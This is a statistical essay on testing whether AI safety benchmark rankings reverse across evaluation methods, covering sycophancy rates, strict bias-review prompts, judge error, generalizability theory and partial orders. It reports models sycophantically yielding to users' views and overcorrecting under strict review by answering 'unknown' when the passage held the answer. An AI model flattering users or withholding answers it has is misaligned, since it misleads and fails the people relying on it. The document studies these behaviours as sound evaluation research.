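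Even if the effect is causal, how often a model mentions the user's views is only part of the explanation. If Opus had mentioned them as rarely as Llama did, with the rates in its row unchanged, it would have resisted the user's opinion 39.0% of the time instead of 32.2%. That 6.8-point gain is less than half of its 16.8-point loss. Opus also reacted much more strongly than GPT-5.2 when the views were present.

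### Stricter review prompts

In another experiment, Gringras gave six models 300 BBQ questions directly and through chains of four calls that reviewed the answer for bias. Only the strictness of the review instructions varied between the chains. The mildest changed accuracy by less than 4 points for every model, so the extra calls alone did little. The strictest lowered it by these amounts:

| Model | Direct | Strictest review | Loss (points) |
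|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 96.3% | 94.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 89.7% | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7% | 79.7% | 13.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92.0% | 87.7% | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 91.3% | 79.0% | 12.3 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 88.7% | 66.7% | 22.0 |

Most of the loss came from overcorrection. When the passage contained the answer, the models replied that it was unknown 31.6% of the time under the strictest review, up from 9.4%.

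Mistral's score fell almost ten times as much as Opus's, but only GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 swapped places in the ranking, and GPT-5.2's original lead of 0.7 points could easily have been due to chance. Models with low direct scores tended to lose the most, the opposite of the pattern under map-reduce, so a high direct score does not predict a large loss under every method.

### Prediction, mechanism and replication

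A moderator is more credible if researchers predicted it, can explain it and have found it more than once:

| Moderator | Predicted in advance | Mechanism | Found more than once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 family | No | None specific to Gemma | In three sizes, but one study |
| Fine-tuning | No | Untested | No |
| Reasoning in Qwen3 | Yes, from earlier studies | Possible dip in refusal | Yes, with conflicting results for mid-sized models |
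| Direct score | No | Partly arithmetic | No, and the opposite under strict review |
| Passing on the user's views | No | Plausible but untested | No |
| Sensitivity to strict review | Partly, from a pilot | Overcorrection | In the pilot and the larger run |

Reasoning in Qwen3 is the best-supported predictor, because separate teams found that it weakened refusals of openly harmful requests. The evidence on review prompts comes from a single researcher, Gringras. In the pilot, with 50 questions per condition, strict review raised Opus's accuracy by 4 points but lowered DeepSeek's by 12 and GPT-5.2's by 22. In the larger run, Opus was again the most resistant of the three, but GPT-5.2's loss shrank to about the same size as DeepSeek's. Gringras preregistered the larger run but did not carry out the planned statistical tests.

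A model's sensitivity to one method also poorly predicts its sensitivity to another. Opus lost the least under strict review but gained the most on sycophancy when Gringras removed the answer options. GPT-5.2 gained the least from that change but lost the second most under strict review, after Mistral.

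## How to test for a real reversal

Few features of a model reliably predict how its score will change with the method, so a claimed reversal usually needs its own test. GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 appeared to switch places on sycophancy when free text replaced the printed options. That result is a good candidate for testing because it rests on only 70 questions.

### The same questions under every method

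A test of this claim should use a crossed design, in which every model answers the same questions under every method. Two models and two methods give four cells, each holding one model's responses under one method. If the cells used different questions, a difference between the questions could look like an effect of the method. For example, the multiple-choice ranking of GPT-5.2 and Opus differed between Gringras's two sets of sycophancy questions.

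Testing both models on the same questions also reduces noise. Testers can subtract one model's score from the other's on each question and base the standard error on those differences, as *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) explains. If the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5 across questions, this halves the number of questions the study needs.

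Several responses to each question show how much a model varies by chance, but they add less information than new questions do. In *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), 13 repetitions of 36 coding tasks gave 468 comparisons per model. Because results on the same task were alike, these were worth only 38 to 195 independent comparisons. Testers also need to check that each repetition was actually run. In *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026), judges were asked to score the same answers again, but 99.8% of the repeated scores were at first copies that the software had stored from the previous call, which would have made the judges look perfectly consistent.

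### Equal effort for every model

Each model also needs an equal chance to do well. In late 2024, government testers from the US, the UK and Singapore ran the same mathematics benchmark on the same model and got different results. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* reports that they traced the differences to how their programs read the answers and how many tokens they allowed.

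Such details can affect only one model. In the scaffold study, 3.0% of Gemini 3 Pro's multiple-choice answers were unreadable when requests went through OpenRouter, an intermediary that resells access to many models, compared with 0.6% through Google's own services. The OpenRouter calls had a limit of 1,024 tokens. Testers can catch such problems by reading raw answers from every cell and publishing the share that were unreadable or cut off.

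### Human labels in every cell

All four cells should use the same scoring rule, and people should check it in each one. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that comparing models is more fragile than scoring a single model, because a judge's error rates may differ between models. Suppose two models each respond safely 80% of the time, and the judge passes 95% of the safe responses from either. If it also passes 20% of model A's unsafe responses and 40% of model B's, their scores will be 80% and 84%. If the judge is more lenient towards model B's unsafe responses only with free text, it could make a small true lead for model A look like a reversal.

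Testers can correct for the judge's errors by having people label a random sample of responses from each cell, then shifting that cell's safety rate by the average difference between the human and judge verdicts. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) calls such human-labelled data essential for reliable results.

A small sample of human labels is not enough. In the example, the judge gives the wrong verdict on 8% of model A's responses. With 100 labels, the correction to model A's rate would have a standard error of 2.8 points, and the gap between the two models would be even less certain. Human labelers also make mistakes, and *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that these errors carry over into the correction.

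### A prediction with a mechanism

Before collecting any data, the testers should name the two models, the two methods and the expected direction of each gap. Von Hippel and Schuetze also recommend proposing a mechanism that predicts who will respond more strongly to a treatment.

A proposed explanation for a reversal can also be tested. For example, Opus may do better on free text because it no longer sees an option that agrees with the user. If so, adding that option to the free-text question as an example reply should remove most of the gain. If the gain remains, the explanation is wrong, and the free-text scoring becomes a more likely cause.

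*What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026) describes analyses that were each written down, with their scripts frozen, before they were run, and it reports the predictions that failed. One was that scores computed on two graphics processors would agree to within 0.05 in at least 95% of cases, but only 37% to 41% did.

### How many responses a test needs

Suppose safety rates are near 80%, and model A is truly 5 points ahead under one method and 5 points behind under the other. The testers want an 80% chance of passing the Gail-Simon test, which requires the two gaps to be in opposite directions and each more than 1.645 standard errors from zero.

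1. If the two gaps are independent, each must pass with a probability of √0.8, or 0.894.
2. A standard normal variable is below 1.25 with that probability, so each true gap must be 1.645 + 1.25, or about 2.9, standard errors.
3. The standard error must therefore be 5/2.9, or about 1.73 points.
4. The standard error of a gap between two rates near 80% is √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2/n). Setting this to 0.0173 gives an n of about 1,070 independent responses per cell, or 4,280 in total.

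For true gaps of +2 and −2 points, the standard error must be 2.5 times smaller, which requires 6.25 times as many responses, or about 6,700 per cell and 26,800 in total. HarmBench has only 400 requests, too few to reliably detect a reversal of either size.

Naming the pair in advance reduces the number of responses needed. If the testers had to correct for ten possible pairs, the threshold would rise to 2.58 standard errors, and detecting gaps of 5 points would take about 1,870 responses per cell instead of 1,070.

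Asking each question several times does little to reduce the number of questions needed. In Larsen's results for Llama 3.1 8B, responses to the same question had a correlation of 0.66. At that correlation, five responses to each of 780 questions provide as much information as one response to each of 1,070. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a general formula that accounts for both shared questions and repeated answers, and suggests that benchmark creators use it to decide how many questions to write.

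These figures all assume that every response is scored correctly. If the judge is wrong 8% of the time, the testers would need about 540 human labels per cell to match the precision of 1,070 correctly scored responses, no matter how many responses the judge scored.

The sycophancy claim would take far fewer questions to test, because its gaps are larger. With rates near 50% and true gaps of 15 points, about 190 questions per cell would be enough. Gringras used 70 in the format experiment but already has a set of 500.

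A claim about model families requires testing many models, not just using many questions. If one family leads by 5 points under one method and trails by 5 under the other, and scores within each family have a standard deviation of 5 points, the same steps show that about 17 versions per family are needed. Few developers have that many models worth testing. For gaps of 15 points, three or four versions per family would be enough.

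### Generalizability theory

A leaderboard raises a broader question, which is how well its ranking would hold up if the testers had chosen other methods and questions. Lee Cronbach, who started the search for aptitude-treatment interactions, also worked on this problem. Generalizability theory, which Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, splits the variation in scores into parts due to the model, the method, the item and their interactions. The generalizability coefficient is:

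G = V(model) / [V(model) + V(model × method)/m + V(model × item)/i + V(rest)/(m × i)]

V is a variance, m is the number of methods and i is the number of items. G is 1 if differences between the models' average scores are entirely stable, and 0 if they come entirely from the particular methods and items. A method that lowers every model's score equally does not affect G, because it does not change the models' order.

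In this fictional example, each rate comes from so many questions that only the methods matter:

| | Multiple choice | Free text | Agent program | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 92 | 82 | 84 | 86 |
| Model B | 82 | 84 | 74 | 80 |
| Model C | 72 | 74 | 76 | 74 |

The average scores for the three methods are 82, 80 and 78. Without an interaction, model A would score 88 on multiple choice, which is its average of 86 plus the 2 points by which multiple choice exceeds the overall average of 80. It scores 92, 4 points more. Six of the nine scores differ from their expected values by 4 points, and the other three match. The squared differences add up to 96, and dividing by (3 − 1) × (3 − 1) = 4 gives an interaction variance of 24.

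The three models' averages have a variance of 36. Each average covers three methods, so it still contains a third of the interaction variance of 24, or 8. The remaining 28 is the variance due to the models. G is 28/36, or 0.78, for the average over all three methods, and 28/(28 + 24), or 0.54, for a single method. Reaching 0.9 would take eight methods.

Adding questions would not raise the 0.54, because the interaction with the method remains. Anand shows the same limit for judges, using 350,000 judgments of 42 systems. On MT-Bench, G for a single judge could not exceed 0.60 with any number of questions when the judge could be any of the nine. With only the six current-generation judges, the limit was 0.80. Asking judges to pick the better of two answers, instead of scoring each separately, raised the limit to 0.99, although the answer shown first won 8.6 percentage points more often.

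Repeated runs can therefore give a false sense of reliability. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026), a tutorial with simulated data, describes a judge that gave nearly the same scores each time it used a single set of instructions (agreement of about 0.93). When other judges and wordings counted as equally acceptable, G was only 0.74. Five runs raised G to 0.78, while four runs spread over two judges and two wordings raised it to 0.88.

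A buyer who will use only one method does not need G across methods. How a model responds to that method is part of what the test should measure, so the interaction no longer counts as error.

Testers can run a small crossed pilot to find out which conditions are worth varying. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports a pilot on 141 responses to prompts from a safety benchmark. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the estimated safety rate, and the wording of the prompt for less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three wordings cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost of the original design. The largest design cost 120 times as much and reduced the error by only another 5%. These figures concern the average safety rate. A judge that is equally strict with every model changes that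 average but not the ranking, so leaderboard operators should run their own pilots.

### What Gringras's data show

Gringras split the variation in the scaffold study's 60,112 responses in a similar way:

| Source | Share of variation |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | 15.1% |
| Model × benchmark | 1.9% |
| Model | 1.5% |
| Scaffold × benchmark | 1.5% |
| Model × scaffold | 0.5% |
| Scaffold | 0.5% |
| Remainder | 77.6% |

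The remainder is mostly variation between individual responses. The benchmark explains about 33 times as much variation as the scaffold, but this is weak evidence about rankings, because a hard benchmark lowers every model's score. The interactions with the model are more relevant. The interaction between model and benchmark is slightly larger than the effect of the model itself, while the interaction between model and scaffold is about a third as large.

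G was 0.251 for the average over all benchmarks and scaffolds, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. The published figures imply a standard deviation of about 2.6 points for the stable differences between models and about 4.5 points for the error. If so, a model's lead in the overall average is probably due more to the particular mix of tests than to a lasting difference in safety.

An interval from 0 to 0.879 is too wide to support that conclusion or its opposite. At the lower end, the average would be useless for predicting how the models would rank on other tests, and at the upper end it would be quite a good guide. The earlier post reported a G of 0.000 and concluded that no overall safety score could achieve "non-zero measurement reliability", even though its interval ran from 0 to 0.752. The revised paper says only that the data cannot settle the question. The estimate also depends on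 the analysis, rising to 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark and to 0.37 with a method that can include Gemini despite its missing results.

The interval is wide because only five models had complete results. Even with perfect measurement, a variance estimated from five normally distributed values has a 95% interval that runs from about a third of the estimate to about eight times it. Narrowing the interval substantially would require more models, because adding questions would have little effect.

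A low G would not show that scaffolds reverse rankings either. The interaction between model and benchmark made up 58.8% of the variance in this analysis, and the benchmarks measure different properties.

### Shrinking the largest results

Testers who compare many pairs of models should shrink their estimates before reporting the most striking one. Von Hippel and Schuetze correct leaderboard scores for regression to the mean by multiplying each estimate by the true variance divided by the variance of the estimates. Suppose the estimated interactions have a variance of 25 and each has a standard error of 4 points. Subtracting the squared standard error, 16, leaves 9 as the variance of the true interactions, so the multiplier is 9/25, or 0.36. An apparent interaction of 15 points shrinks to 5.4, which is too small to reverse the order of two models that started 8 points apart.

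*Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (2016) proves that shrunken estimates are closer to the truth on average. In this example, the typical error falls from 4 points to 2.4. However, the method understates a rare reversal that really is large, and testers still have to correct for the number of comparisons.

*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates the effect of luck at the top of a leaderboard by repeatedly re-ranking the models on random sets of tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, two models tied for first place with 79.2%, and correcting for luck lowered both to 78.3%. The top score on this benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than the correction.

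### Showing that an order is stable

A test can miss a real reversal, so showing that an order is stable requires an equivalence test, which checks whether a difference is too small to matter. Gringras used one for the scaffolds' average effects, with a margin of 2 points, chosen as the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a decision to deploy a model. The 90% confidence interval for ReAct's effect, −1.19 to −0.30 points, lay entirely within that margin, so the effect counted as negligible even though it was statistically significant.

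An average can pass this test even when individual results do not. Only 4 of the 12 combinations of scaffold and benchmark passed, and ReAct's effect on the models' overall scores ranged from −2.8 points for Mistral to +2.4 for Llama 4. A study of rankings should therefore test the interaction itself, which requires many responses. With rates near 80% and no true interaction, a study needs about 2,200 independent responses per cell for an 80% chance of showing that the interaction is within 5 points, and about 13,700 for a margin of 2 points.

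Showing that one model leads under both methods often takes fewer responses. If model A is truly 5 points ahead under each, the 1,070 responses per cell from the earlier calculation are enough.

### Specification curves

The direction of a gap can also depend on choices in the analysis, such as whether unreadable answers count as unsafe. A specification curve repeats the analysis with many reasonable combinations of these choices and plots all the results in order. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) includes an example with 960 combinations.

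Gringras listed 29 such choices before collecting data, then varied three of them in a main curve with 18 combinations and nine in an exploratory curve with 384. The harm from map-reduce was significant in all 18 combinations. The critic had a much less consistent effect, lowering safety by 0.8 points in the main analysis but significantly improving it in 74.2% of the exploratory combinations.

For a claimed reversal, the specification curve should show both gaps, so readers can see whether either one changes sign. The share of combinations that agree is not a probability, because all the combinations use the same data. A curve also covers only the choices somebody thought to vary. For example, the specification curve did not reveal the bug that counted the pronoun "I" as an answer option. Gringras found it by reading the raw answers.

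### Replication when models keep changing

Even a well-designed study can produce a false reversal, so another team should repeat it with new questions and then with other versions of the models. One objection is that developers replace their models too quickly for this to be useful. Gringras tested models from February 2026 and revised the paper in October. Anthropic had already released Opus 5 by July, so a replication with Opus 4.6 would now help few buyers.

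This is a good reason not to rely on old rankings, but a weaker reason to skip replication. Most of the work is in writing the questions, building the software and checking the judge, and testers can reuse much of it for the next model. The mechanism behind a reversal may also affect later models, for example if a scaffold drops the answer options.

Researchers can also test a prediction on models released after they made it. If free text favours Claude models on sycophancy questions, the next Claude model should gain more from that format than the next GPT model. If it does not, buyers will know the earlier result no longer applies.

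Developers may also update a model without notice, which makes exact replication impossible. Kishore advises researchers to record version identifiers and access dates, keep the raw outputs and use open-weight models where they can. Anyone who has downloaded such a model can run the same version years later, although many buyers are more interested in models they cannot download.

### Tiers and partial orders

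A numbered ranking implies that every model is better than the one below it, even when the data do not show this. Two rankings can agree closely overall even when the order of some items is unreliable. Du, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, ranked 20 prompts for a given model on random sets of 200 exam questions. For one model, the average rank correlation between sets was 0.86, but two sets produced the same best prompt only 10% of the time.

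One solution is to group models into tiers. Xu and colleagues calculate a range of plausible ranks for each model and put models in the same tier if their ranges all share at least one rank. On SWE-bench Verified, the top tier contains 13 of the 173 models.

Tiers work less well when rankings depend on the method, because a model may belong near the top under one method and near the bottom under another. A partial order works better because it places model A above model B only if A is reliably ahead under every method, and otherwise leaves the pair unordered. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) similarly labels each pair of models as resolved or unresolved for a given prompt. If the data show that A is above B and B is above C, then A is also above C, and *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) shows that this inference adds no further risk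 of error.

The scaffold study's sycophancy results show what this looks like in practice. Five models form ten pairs, and either model in a pair could be ahead, so there are 20 possible claims. Correcting for all of them raises the threshold to about 2.8 standard errors. These are the results for five of the pairs, treating the two models' samples as independent:

| Pair | Lead with direct calls | Lead with map-reduce | Order |
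|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 over Llama 4 | 31.5 points (11.9 standard errors) | 16.0 (5.2) | GPT-5.2 above |
| GPT-5.2 over Mistral | 10.3 (3.4) | 12.4 (4.0) | GPT-5.2 above |
| GPT-5.2 over DeepSeek | 7.9 (2.6) | 15.4 (5.0) | Unresolved |
| Opus over GPT-5.2 | 6.5 (2.1) | −13.6 (−4.4) | Unresolved |
| Opus over Llama 4 | 38.0 (14.4) | 2.4 (0.8) | Unresolved |

The other five pairs are also unresolved, so the partial order shows only that GPT-5.2 ranks above Llama 4 and Mistral. Opus, which ranks first with direct calls, is not reliably above or below any other model across both methods. A buyer who will use only direct calls can ignore the map-reduce results. With direct calls, Opus is clearly less sycophantic than DeepSeek, Mistral and Llama 4, but whether it ranks above GPT-5.2 is still unresolved.
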